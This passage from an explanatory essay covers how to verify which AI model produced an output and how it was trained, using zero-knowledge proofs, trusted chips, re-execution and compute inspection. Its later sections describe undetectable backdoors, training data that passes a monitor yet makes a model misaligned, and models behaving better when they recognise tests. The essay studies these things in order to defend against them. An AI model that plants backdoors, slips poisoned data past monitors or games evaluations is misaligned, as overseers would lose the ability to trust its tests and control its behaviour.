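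In Certificate Transparency, it is easy to find a reader who can recognise a false entry. Google knew which certificates it had requested, so it could spot one it had not. An AI agent's log contains several kinds of entries, and for some of them no reader has the knowledge to recognise a false one.

| Entry in the agent's log | Who could notice that it is false |
|---|---|
| The published model file has this hash | Anyone with a copy of the file |
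| The agent paid a supplier 4,000 dollars | The bank and the supplier, from their own books |
| The supplier sent this invoice | The supplier |
| This model approved the payment | Only the company that ran it, unless there is separate evidence about the computation |
| A manager read the invoice before approving it | Only the manager |

Missing entries are harder to notice than false ones. Numbering the entries reveals a deletion, but an action that nobody logged leaves no gap in the numbers. Certificate Transparency and Apple's servers get around this by making anything outside the log useless, since browsers reject unlogged certificates and phones withhold data from servers running unlogged software. The firm that pays suppliers could do the same by telling its bank to refuse any payment without an inclusion proof. This works for actions that need somebody's cooperation, but not for actions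 like those of OpenAI's agents, which broke into other organisations' websites in 2026 without it.

### The KelpDAO theft

Blockchain engineers use the term "oracle problem" for the difficulty of getting true facts onto a ledger. Oracles are the services that report outside facts to smart contracts. The problem is most dangerous when a contract pays out immediately on an oracle's report, as happened in one of the largest thefts of 2026.

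KelpDAO issues a token called rsETH, which represents ether that its customers have staked. Customers could use it on other blockchains through a bridge, a smart contract on Ethereum that locked the tokens while equivalent ones circulated elsewhere. The contract released tokens when it received a message that the equivalents had come back. Ethereum's nodes can't read other blockchains, so the contract relied on an outside verifier to sign each message. LayerZero Labs, which developed the messaging system, ran that verifier.

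On 18 April 2026 thieves took 116,500 tokens, worth about $292 million. LayerZero (2026) reported that attackers had deceived one of its developers six weeks earlier and then gained control of servers that the verifier used to read the other blockchain. These servers gave the verifier false answers while giving LayerZero's monitoring tools correct ones. The attackers also overwhelmed an outside source of the same information, which left the verifier with only the servers they controlled. The verifier signed a forged message with its genuine key, and the contract released the tokens. Two security companies that LayerZero hired attributed the attack to North Korea.

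No one had to break the cryptography or find a bug in the contract, which "did exactly what it was designed to do", according to Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026). The false report concerned another ledger, not the physical world, and that ledger's public record contained no such transfer. The contract paid anyway because it could check only the verifier's signature. A contract that paid an AI agent whenever a monitoring service certified the agent's good behaviour would have the same weakness.

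KelpDAO's bridge had relied on a single verifier. LayerZero reported that the bridge's owner had previously required two and then reduced the number to one. According to the news site The Defiant, Kelp replied that LayerZero had approved the arrangement. Both accounts may be true. LayerZero now refuses to act as the only verifier for any application and has made three verifiers the default. Kelp has moved its bridge to Chainlink, a LayerZero competitor.

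### Ways to get truer entries

Using several oracles helps a great deal if they fail independently. If a contract follows the majority of five oracles, each of which gives a false report 1% of the time, it goes wrong only when at least three reports are false at once. There are ten ways to choose three oracles out of five, so the probability is about 10 × 0.01³, or one in 100,000. But if all five read from the same server, and that server is wrong 1% of the time, so is the contract. A second verifier would have forced KelpDAO's attackers to deceive both, but it would have added much less protection if it had used the same data sources as the first.

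The measuring device can also sign its data, so that nobody can alter a reading undetected on its way to the ledger. The signature identifies the device but doesn't show what was in front of it. If someone puts a lorry's thermometer in an ice box, it will sign an accurate reading of the temperature in the box while the cargo spoils. Cameras that follow the C2PA standard have a similar weakness, since they can sign a photograph of a screen. In September 2025 a photographer found that Nikon's Z6III would sign a picture it hadn't taken if he used the multiple-exposure feature. Nikon suspended the signing service and revoked its certificates.

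Signatures from people whose interests conflict can also help. If the supplier signs for the 4,000 dollars and the firm signs for the goods, a false entry about either requires both of them to lie. They might still collude, for example to deceive a tax office.

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding research on this problem. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025), the agency starts from the premise that encryption and digital signatures made online business possible but don't extend into the physical world. Its *Scaling Trust* programme has nearly £50 million for tools and research that would let AI agents deal with each other securely. One recipient is the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), announced on 9 November 2026 with a grant of £2.4 million.

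In CCTI's example, a manufacturer's agent is looking for a supplier. A supplier's agent replies that its company meets the specification, has a low carbon footprint and is financially sound, but the records that would prove this are confidential. Human auditors now handle such cases, but CCTI considers them too slow and expensive for agents that negotiate at scale. It plans to develop attestations that bind data to its source, and then combine them into proofs that don't disclose the data. It hypothesizes that agents with such proofs will reach agreements that people, or agents without the proofs, would not.

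For the carbon footprint, the factory's electricity meters could sign their readings, and a zero-knowledge proof could show that the total was below a limit without revealing how much the factory produced. The manufacturer would no longer have to take the supplier's word for the total. But CCTI's aim of doing this "without trusted intermediaries" looks too ambitious, because the manufacturer would still have to trust whoever made and installed the meters. The supplier could also run some of its machines from a diesel generator that has no meter. An inspector would have to visit the factory to rule that out, but a single visit could support negotiations with many buyers.

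## Whether anyone can prove which model ran and how it was trained

The firm's payment log records a model name for each approved payment, but only the provider that ran the model knows whether that name is correct. The firm sends a prompt and sees only the text that comes back. If the provider had passed one request in twenty to a cheaper model, the replies would probably have looked much the same.

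### Looking for a substitute from outside

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls this model substitution and describes several ways to hide it. A provider can run the advertised model at lower numerical precision, swap models on a random subset of requests, or use the real model only when it recognises an auditor's benchmark questions.

Auditors have tried to detect model substitution from the replies alone. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested a method that flagged 78% of services that answered every request with a different model. The method flagged only 8% of services that ran the right model with a slightly different temperature, the setting that controls how random the replies are. But it flagged 61% of those that ran the right model with a different amount of reasoning. Such a flag might be useful to a customer who had paid for long reasoning, but it isn't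 evidence of another model.

A provider that only occasionally substitutes another model for the advertised one is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026) treats this as the case that matters economically, because the provider saves money while most replies remain genuine. If 5% of replies come from a substitute, an auditor who sends 80 prompts will see about four of them. The method in *API-TAIL* needs a copy of the advertised model to calculate how likely that model was to write each reply. Even with a copy, an auditor can mistake an honest provider's settings for fraud, because providers choose their own temperature, hidden instructions and penalties for repeated words, usually without telling anyone.

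This kind of audit can give the firm reason to suspect its provider, but it can't prove which model approved a particular payment in March, because that requires evidence about the computation itself.

### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. Suppose a provider says that C is the product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, A and B. Recomputing C the ordinary way takes 4,096³ multiplications, or about 69 billion.

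In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a check that takes much less computation. The checker picks a random column of 4,096 numbers, r, and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is correct, the two are equal. Multiplying a matrix by a column takes 4,096² multiplications, and the check does this three times (B by r, A by the result, and C by r), for a total of about 50 million. Recomputing C takes about 1,400 times as many.

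For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the provider writes 51 instead of 50. The checker picks r = (3, 5). Then Br is (45, 61) and A(Br) is (167, 379), while the provider's matrix times r gives (167, 384). The second numbers differ, so the checker rejects the answer.

A wrong C passes the check only if r happens to cancel the error. Suppose the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, one entry of C is wrong, and the checker has picked every number in r except the one that multiplies that entry. Exactly one of the p possible values for the remaining number would hide the error, so the chance of missing it is 1/p, or about one in two billion for a prime of about two billion. The provider must commit to C before it learns r, or it could choose an error that r cancels.

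Freivalds' check requires the firm to give the checker the matrices, which include the model's weights. It also covers only multiplication, and a language model performs other operations between multiplications. Zero-knowledge proofs overcome both limitations.

### How a proof of inference works

To prove inference (running a trained model to get an answer), the provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the provider can't change the weights afterwards but can reveal the values at chosen positions and prove that they match the commitment. The provider then writes the whole computation as equations between whole numbers modulo a prime. A matrix product becomes a set of sums. Functions that are hard to express as arithmetic, such as the exponentials in a model's attention step, become lookups in a fixed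 table of permitted inputs and outputs, and the proof shows that every pair the provider used appears in the table.

The provider proves the sums with sumcheck, a method that uses random numbers much as Freivalds' check does. For example, the provider might claim that the values of g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy add up to 11 when x and y are each set to 0 or 1 in all four combinations.

The provider sends the partial sum with x left open, g(x, 0) + g(x, 1), which is 2 + 7x. The checker confirms that this formula's values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 11 (2 + 9), then picks a random number, say x = 4, where the formula gives 30. Next the provider sends g(4, y), which is 9 + 12y. The checker confirms that this formula's values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 30 (9 + 21), then picks another random number, say y = 10, where the formula gives 129. Finally, the checker computes g(4, 10) directly and also gets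 129.

If the provider had claimed 12, it would have had to start with a false formula, such as 2 + 8x. This passes the first test, but at x = 4 it gives 34 instead of the true value, 30, so the provider has to send another false formula to support the 34. The last step reveals the false claim unless the checker picks a number at which a false formula and the true one agree. There is at most one such number for each false formula, because two different straight lines meet at one point at most.

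The method saves nothing with four terms, but each round halves the number of terms left, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes only 12 rounds. In the last step, the checker needs the value of the weights at one random point, and the provider supplies it by opening the commitment. To avoid exchanging messages with every customer, the provider derives the "random" numbers by hashing everything it has sent so far. It can't choose them, and anyone can check the finished proof later. A zero-knowledge version also masks the messages with more random numbers, so they don't reveal the weights.

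The equations hold only modulo a prime, which is 2,130,706,433 in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026). A false value that differs from the true one by this amount would satisfy them, so the system must also prove that every number stays within a range where this can't happen.

### Speed and cost

In 2024, a system called zkLLM proved the inference of a language model with 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers, also called weights). It took 803 seconds to prove a pass over 2,048 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. In *Toward Web 4.0*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) judged proofs for large language models too slow for important autonomous work. Results from November 2026 have made much of that judgement out of date.

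| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 2.6, on one A100 | Under 0.2 MB | Yes |
| Sable (November 2026) | 32.5 billion | 41 to 65, on one RTX PRO 6000 | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | 400 billion, about 17 billion used per token | 111, on one H100 | 18.8 MB | Yes |

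Anthropic developed FlashProve with collaborators at several universities and companies. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the commitment takes about 39 minutes per model and then covers roughly 16 million requests. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

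Attestable, the company behind a third system, says it reached 53 tokens per second on a 31-billion-parameter model. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* found that, as of 12 August 2026, outsiders could not rerun the benchmark, and could not assess the system's security because Attestable had not disclosed which proof system it used.

Proving still takes far more GPU time than inference. FlashProve uses 72 to 94 times as much as a standard serving program running the same model. Solberg reports 41 to 50 times for Sable compared with Sable's own serving program, but the figure is about 90 times compared with a faster standard one. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices, or about $16 per million tokens.

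Xia, Xu and Wang give several reasons why the proofs take so many computing resources. AI chips are built for low-precision arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic on larger numbers. The prover also has to account for the weights and every intermediate value, and there are far more intermediate values than GPU memory can hold. For one 16,384-token sequence, Sable has to commit to about 600 billion numbers, so it works through the model one layer at a time and recomputes what it can't store.

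A customer doesn't need a proof of every reply. Razzaq (2026) notes in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that the system proves requests in batches after the fact. The customer could therefore demand proofs for 100 randomly chosen replies at the end of each month. If the provider had substituted a cheaper model for 5% of replies, the chance of catching at least one substitution would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If the provider had served a million replies that month, 100 proofs at 90 times the cost of inference would add about 1% to its computing bill. The contract would have to treat a missing proof as a failed one.

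### What the proof covers

The firm would have to accept a slightly different model. Ordinary inference uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds intermediate results and can give different results between runs. Sable and FlashProve both replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, and the provider must serve that version.

Sable's 32.5-billion-parameter model gives the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Its score falls from 83.2% to 81.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 88.6% to 88.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These losses would be acceptable for many purposes, but a company that competes on quality may object, because two common methods of compressing the same model lose at most 0.2 points on MMLU. Solberg traced about a third of the loss to one step that rounds too coarsely, and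 estimates that fixing it would make proofs of 4,096 tokens take 1.3 times as long.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid substituting whole numbers by proving replies from unmodified commercial software, including any hidden instructions and reasoning. Most measurements so far are on small models. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

Proofs also differ in how much of a reply they cover. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context and, by default, checks only the next token. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. It doesn't check random sampling, so a provider could choose among likely words, and a reply the provider cut short would pass as complete. Solberg, whose company built the rival system Sable, says it covers the whole reply, including the sampling and where the model stopped.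 But each Sable proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights entirely. Sable therefore suits open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

Software errors are another risk. FlashProve's designers proved the protocol correct in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and wrote a reference verifier in it. Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the everyday code match. The prover hasn't been formally checked, but this matters less because a fault in it should only produce proofs that the verifier rejects.

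A commitment doesn't prove that the provider has named the model truthfully. A provider could commit to a cheap model, call it the expensive one, and still give valid proofs. With an open-weight model and a scheme like Sable's, the firm can download the weights, compute the commitment and compare it with the provider's. With a closed model, it can establish only that the same weights produced every reply. This is still useful if an independent evaluator demanded proofs while testing the model, because customers can then look for the same commitment in their own proofs and know that they are getting the model the evaluator tested. A valid proof doesn't show that the model's answer is harmless, however.

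### Running the model again

The most obvious way to check a computation is to repeat it. This is hard with AI models because two computers can run the same model correctly on the same input and get different results. A common floating-point format keeps 24 binary digits, so it rounds 16,777,217 to 16,777,216. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 therefore gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. GPUs add up thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order varies with the chip, the software and how many users' requests the chip is handling together. Most of the resulting differences are tiny, but occasionally one changes which token scores highest, and every later token then depends on that change.

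Optimistic machine learning, or opML, accepts a result unless somebody challenges it within a set period. After a challenge, the two sides compare their results halfway through the computation. If these agree, the dispute lies in the second half, and otherwise in the first. They keep halving the disputed part until one step remains, which takes about 30 rounds for a computation of a billion steps. A smart contract then carries out only that step and rules against whoever got it wrong. opML does the arithmetic in a fixed way so that honest parties get the same result on any machine. Its designers ran a model with 7 billion parameters on an ordinary PC without a GPU.

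Verde, which the company Gensyn introduced in 2025, applies the same idea to several providers that run the same job. The result is correct if at least one of them is honest. The referee narrows a disagreement to one operation, such as a single matrix product, and reruns only that. Gensyn also wrote a software library that fixes the order of additions so that different makes of GPU produce identical results.

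These schemes need someone to check the results, and that person has little reason to do so if nobody ever cheats. The challenger also needs the model's weights and the prompt. This works for an open-weight model answering public questions, but not for most commercial services, which keep their weights private, or for the firm's confidential invoices. The result also isn't final until the challenge period ends, which is a problem if the firm's agent has already paid.

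*TOPLOC*, a method published in 2025, tolerates small differences between machines. The provider stores a short fingerprint of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token. A checker with the same model processes the finished text, computes the activations again and tests whether they are close enough. This is faster than generating the reply, because the checker already has all the tokens and can process them together. In tests, the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision that the researchers tried and raised no false alarms, even when the two sides used different types of GPU. These results don't rule out a computation that takes less work and is designed to produce similar activations, so Xia, Xu and Wang class the guarantee as statistical.

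### Chips that vouch for their code

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that runs code in isolation. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip. When a program starts, the chip hashes it and signs the hash to produce an attestation. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and checks that the hash matches the program it expected. Only then does it send its data, encrypted so that only the protected area can read it. The attestation provides evidence about the model only if the attested program also hashes the weights as it loads them.

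Phala, which sells confidential computing, found that this kind of protection slowed most typical language-model requests on NVIDIA's H100 by less than 7%, and the largest models by almost nothing. Where only the main processor is protected, it can send the heavy computation to an ordinary GPU and check the results. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh built such a system in 2018, using Freivalds' algorithm to check the matrix products. According to Xia, Li and colleagues, it ran 6 to 20 times faster than doing everything inside the protected area.

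The customer has to trust the manufacturer and hope that nobody has tampered with the machine. In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Battering RAM defeated protections in Intel and AMD server chips with about $50 of hardware. TEE.fail cost less than $1,000 and obtained attestation keys from recent Intel chips. The researchers used those keys to forge attestations that looked genuine, and could also pass off AI work as protected by an NVIDIA GPU when it wasn't.

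Intel and AMD replied that they don't claim their products resist such physical attacks, and noze notes that NVIDIA makes a similar exception for the H100. The exception is reasonable for a customer who trusts the data centre and fears hackers, but it is a serious problem for one who suspects the provider, because the provider may own the machine and can open it in private. Apple requires attestations from two independent vendors for its servers in Google's data centres, which helps somewhat because a forger would need keys from both.

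### Comparing the methods

| Method | Cost beyond normal inference | Assumptions | What the checker must see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | About 70 to 95 times the inference, for each reply proved | Sound cryptography, a correct verifier, a commitment to the right model | The prompt, the reply and the commitment |
| Re-execution with disputes | At least one repeat run, and a waiting period | One honest party that reruns the work in time, and identical arithmetic | The weights and the prompt |
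| Fingerprint of activations | Little for the provider, part of a run for the checker | An honest checker, and no cheap way to imitate the activations | The weights and the prompt |
| Trusted execution environment | Usually under 7% | An honest manufacturer, safe keys, no physical tampering | The attestation |

For the firm that pays suppliers, attestation is probably the sensible choice today. The firm's AI provider has a reputation to protect and would have to break into its own servers to save a little money on each request. A few random proofs each month would also guard against such tampering, once provers can handle prompts as long as an invoice and its history. Re-execution makes most sense for open-weight models in networks whose members don't know each other, since the weights are already public.

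### What a blockchain adds

None of these methods needs a blockchain to produce its evidence. Anyone with the verifier program can check a proof of inference on a laptop, and the result doesn't depend on how many other people have checked it. A blockchain can provide a public place to record commitments, a way to settle disputes and a means of payment.

The provider's commitment has to be public, dated and the same for every customer. A ledger or a transparency log with witnesses can ensure this. Developers have proposed Ethereum standards for registering models and submitting proofs about them. A smart contract is well suited to settling opML disputes because it can hold deposits from both sides and pay the winner, and neither side can bribe it. It still relies on somebody to issue the challenge, and on miners or validators to include the challenge in a block before the deadline.

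Lagrange, which makes a prover called DeepProve, runs a market where customers pay for proofs in the company's own token and operators bid to produce them. The blockchain handles payment here, and a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the customer paid for it.

A contract could also release a payment only when it receives a valid proof that a certain model produced an answer. The immediate obstacle is proof size, because Ethereum limits blocks to about 10 MB. A FlashProve proof is too large to fit in a block, and Sable's proofs are even larger. The usual remedy is a second, much smaller proof that somebody has checked the first, and Solberg has built part of one for Sable. zkLLM's proofs are already small enough, but they rely on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break.

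A ledger adds the least to attestations. It can preserve the chip's statement but can't show whether the key that signed it was stolen. WireTap demonstrated this on blockchain networks such as Phala and Secret, which had relied on Intel's chips to keep their users' data confidential.

### How a model was trained

A customer may also want to know how the provider trained the model, such as whether it left out copyrighted books or medical records as promised. A government may want to know whether a company trained a model larger than the law allows. Training is much harder to verify than a single reply because it is a very long series of small updates to the weights, each of which depends on the one before.

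Hengrui Jia, Mohammad Yaghini and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021. During training, the developer regularly saves the weights and records which data it used between saves. A verifier later picks some of these saves, repeats the training from each one, and checks whether the result is close to the next save. The original aim was to settle who owned a model. The researchers argued that a thief, who has only the final weights, would have to do as much work as the real developer to fake a plausible training record.

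The argument that forging a training history takes as much work as real training turned out to be wrong. The verifier has to accept small differences, since repeated training never gives exactly the same weights on ordinary hardware. In 2022 Rui Zhang and colleagues used that tolerance to forge histories that passed the test and took less work than real training. Later attacks got around the proposed fixes, and nobody has proved that a forger must do as much work as an honest developer. Exactly reproducible arithmetic, like that in Gensyn's library, would let the verifier require identical results. That removes the tolerance these forgers used but slows training.

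*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way to check what data a model was trained on. The verifier receives the full list of training data, the code and the saved weights. The developer must fix the random order of the data in advance, so that it can't search for a convenient one. The test relies on the fact that language models predict text from recent training a little better than text from much earlier. If the developer says it used certain documents between two saved copies of the model, the later copy should predict them unusually well. If it doesn't, the developer probably trained on something else. The test caught every attack known from work on proof-of-learning.

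Repeating parts of a training run to check its data is better at detecting documents that were left out than documents that were secretly added. A few hundred extra texts may be enough to plant a hidden behaviour, but they barely change the weights, so the verifier would have to repeat the part of training that used them to notice. The verifier also has to see all of the data and the weights, which few companies would show to an outsider.

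Zero-knowledge proofs would solve the problem of secrecy, but they are still far too expensive for full training. The survey by Xia, Xu and Wang describes VeriLoRA, which proves a lighter form of training that changes only a small add-on to an existing model. Proving one step takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, a training run that cost $100 million would cost $100 billion to prove.

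*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids the long series of steps. It proves that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor, so the computation required doesn't depend on how long the training lasted. Its designers estimate that the main operations take 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, based on adding up times from tests of separate operations on artificial data. The proof doesn't show how the model reached its score, which may have involved forbidden data or ten times the permitted computing power.

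### Verifying rules on computing power

Governments that wanted to limit AI training would probably regulate computing power, since the largest models need thousands of specialised chips for months, and chips are easier to track than ideas. Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how inspectors could check compliance with such a rule without seeing anyone's models.

Built-in software on each chip would occasionally store a hash of the weights in the chip's memory. The chips' owner would keep records of its training runs, as in proof-of-learning. Inspectors would read the hashes from a random sample of chips and ask the owner to show which training run each one came from. The owner would do this on computers that both sides trusted, so the data and weights would never leave its control. Governments would also track chips from factory to data centre to make sure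 no one kept a secret stock.

Inspectors need to check only a small sample of chips. Suppose a country has a million chips and uses 10,000 of them, or 1%, for a forbidden run. If inspectors examine 460 chips at random, the chance that at least one took part is 1 − 0.99⁴⁶⁰, or about 99%. This assumes that the million includes every chip the country has and that no one has tampered with the stored hashes. The physical attacks of 2025 make the second assumption doubtful, because a cheating state would own the chips and could spend far more than $1,000 on opening them.

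To address this weakness, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes combining security features on the chips with separate monitoring devices and people, such as inspectors and protected whistleblowers, so that verification doesn't depend on any one safeguard. For example, inspectors could tap the cables between servers, record some of the traffic and have a sample of the work repeated to see whether it matches what the operator declared. Sensors could compare the electricity a data centre uses with the computing it reports. Anyone cheating would have to defeat several of these safeguards at once, but much of the equipment doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against a determined attacker.

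*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes locating chips from showing that known chips are not running a large training job. It also covers how to confirm that test results came from the model in question, a problem well suited to proofs of inference.

Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could also help with checking training, as one of a set of tools for verifying compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. A company would use them to show that its chips had been used to answer customers. But proving that a computation took place doesn't rule out others, which is what the inspector needs to do. The inspector would have to know how many chips there were and how much work each could do, subtract the inference that the company could prove, and ask about the rest. If a data centre with 100,000 chips accounted for 95% of its capacity,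 the other 5% would still be the capacity of 5,000 chips. Proving every reply would also take many times more computing than producing the replies, so the inspector would have to work from samples here too.

*AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a meeting on AI verification, reports that the gap between proving and running a model has narrowed over the past two years, and that real-time proofs for the most advanced models are becoming plausible in the coming years. Groups at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab are working on proofs of how much computing a training run used. Such a proof would let a company show that a declared run had stayed under a legal limit without revealing the model, but inspectors would still have to look for undeclared runs.

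## Whether proof of correct computation shows that a model behaves well

Suppose the firm's provider proves that its committed model approved the payment in March. The firm now knows which model made the decision. The proof is valid even if the invoice was forged, because the model did approve the payment.

A proof of inference shows that there are weights that match the published commitment, and that running the model with those weights on a certain input gives a certain output. A computer can check this by arithmetic because it involves only numbers. The proof does not show whether the model is harmless or honest. Harm depends partly on how a reader uses the output. A list of which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed may protect one reader and help another to hurt someone, although the weights, input and output are identical. Honesty depends on whether the model's answer agrees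 with whatever it internally treats as true, and nobody has a reliable way to read that from the weights.

A claim that a model is safe also covers more than one reply. For example, the claim that a model never helps anyone build a weapon covers every prompt it might receive. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10^5,120 possible prompts of 1,024 tokens, and a proof covers only the ones that somebody has run. A developer might try to support the broader claim by testing the model, screening its training data, and proving that it did both. But testing and screening can both miss dangerous behaviour, even when the proofs are sound.

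### Backdoors that tests cannot find

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's output when the input contains a secret mark. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that whoever trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, can plant a backdoor that no practical amount of testing will reveal. Their example is a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on sample applications and finds it accurate. The company then charges applicants to tell them how to alter the last few digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves them.

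The company can do this by adding a digital signature checker to the model. The checker treats most of the application as a message and the least significant digits as a possible signature on it. If the signature is valid, the model approves the loan, and otherwise it works normally. Only the company has the secret key, so finding an application on which the altered model and the original disagree is as hard as forging a signature. The method works on any classifier and assumes only what nearly all modern cryptography assumes, that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse (one-way functions). Even if the bank collected altered applications from the company's customers, it could not use them to make a new one.

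An engineer who examined the weights might notice the signature checker, but still couldn't trigger it. Goldwasser and colleagues also built a backdoor that stays hidden from an auditor who has all the weights and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that this is a stricter standard because the auditor can look inside the model as well as submit inputs and read outputs. The backdoor applies to networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training doesn't change. The company draws these numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. To tell them from ordinary random numbers, the auditor would have to solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are infeasible. The company flips a decision by adding the pattern to the input, so anyone who sees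 an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to recover the pattern and reuse it.

A backdoored model produces valid proofs of inference, because the backdoor is part of the committed weights. A proof of training wouldn't expose the trick with random numbers either, since the company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. The bank could prevent that trick by supplying the random numbers itself, or by having several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. But this works only if the bank can specify the training procedure, and many customers pay for the provider's expertise as well as its computers. Retraining the model a little may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a company can rebuild any network so that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves it unchanged.

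The fully hidden backdoor of 2022 covers only classifiers with one hidden layer, whereas commercial language models have dozens of layers, all of which change during training. Later work extends to more realistic models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) covers networks with many layers, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) covers image classifiers that are already trained. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), researchers have also built backdoors for language models that nobody can trigger without the key, even with access to the weights, but these are not fully hidden. None of these results shows that a developer could put a fully hidden backdoor in a commercial language model trained in the usual way, but they make it hard to argue that inspection would always find one.

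*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only add mislabelled examples to the training data can't protect a backdoor with a secret key. If a model can learn from labelled examples which inputs should trigger the backdoor, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the same rule by running the same training. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. However, the defender needs examples of triggers, which may be hard to get before an attack. The theorem also doesn't cover other methods, such as tampering with the random numbers or writing the backdoor directly into the weights. A company that trains its own model can use these methods, but an outsider who slips texts into its training data usually can't.

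### Training data that passes screening

A developer could commit to its training data and prove that a screening program had approved every document. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 suggest that this proof would be weaker evidence that the model behaves well than it sounds.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic told the company's model Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning inclined to act against its developers' intentions. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses on real training data. Claude could practise against the monitor and eventually succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. The test was deliberately one-sided, nobody deployed the resulting models, and Anthropic has other defences. But a proof that the monitor had approved each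 document would still have been valid, even though the data made the model misaligned.

A better monitor might catch those texts. But Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that the effect of some examples depends on what else is in the training set, which no check of individual documents can detect. In one experiment, a model trained only on suspect examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time when given a particular instruction, not much more than the untrained model's 4.3%. When they replaced four fifths of the examples with clean ones, the rate rose to 15.7%. With an ordinary instruction, it stayed at about 4.5%. An auditor would have found almost nothing wrong by training a model on the suspect examples alone, or by testing the finished model with ordinary instructions.

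Clarke and colleagues worked with two small language models and a simple image classifier, and haven't tested larger models or the main stage of training. Their result still undermines the assumption behind many data audits that a set of documents is safe if each part is safe.

### How much a clean test record shows

If data checks can't show whether a model behaves well, the developer can test the finished model. For example, the model might pass all 10,000 tests, and the developer might prove that every answer came from the committed weights.

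If the model fails with probability p on each use, the chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. One can ask how large p could be and still leave a 5% chance of a perfect record. For small p, the formula is very close to e^(−pn), which equals 0.05 when pn is about 3. The failure rate could therefore be as high as

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 tests without a failure, it gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate. At that rate, 100 million uses of the model would produce about 30,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. The developer would need about 300 million tests without a failure to lower the limit to one expected failure in 100 million uses. Proofs make the 10,000 results more credible but don't add any more results.

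The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of what users will ask. Goldwasser and colleagues note that random spot checks miss bad behaviour on rare inputs, and an attacker will look for those inputs. A model with a backdoor could pass every test the bank runs and still approve every applicant who has paid for the secret mark.

Language models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may behave better when they do. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only then, as American regulators announced in 2015. The software was the same in the laboratory and on the road, so its hash would have matched in both. Commitments stop a provider from using a better model for the test than for its customers, but they don't prevent the same weights from behaving differently in the two settings.

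### What a developer can prove about a private model

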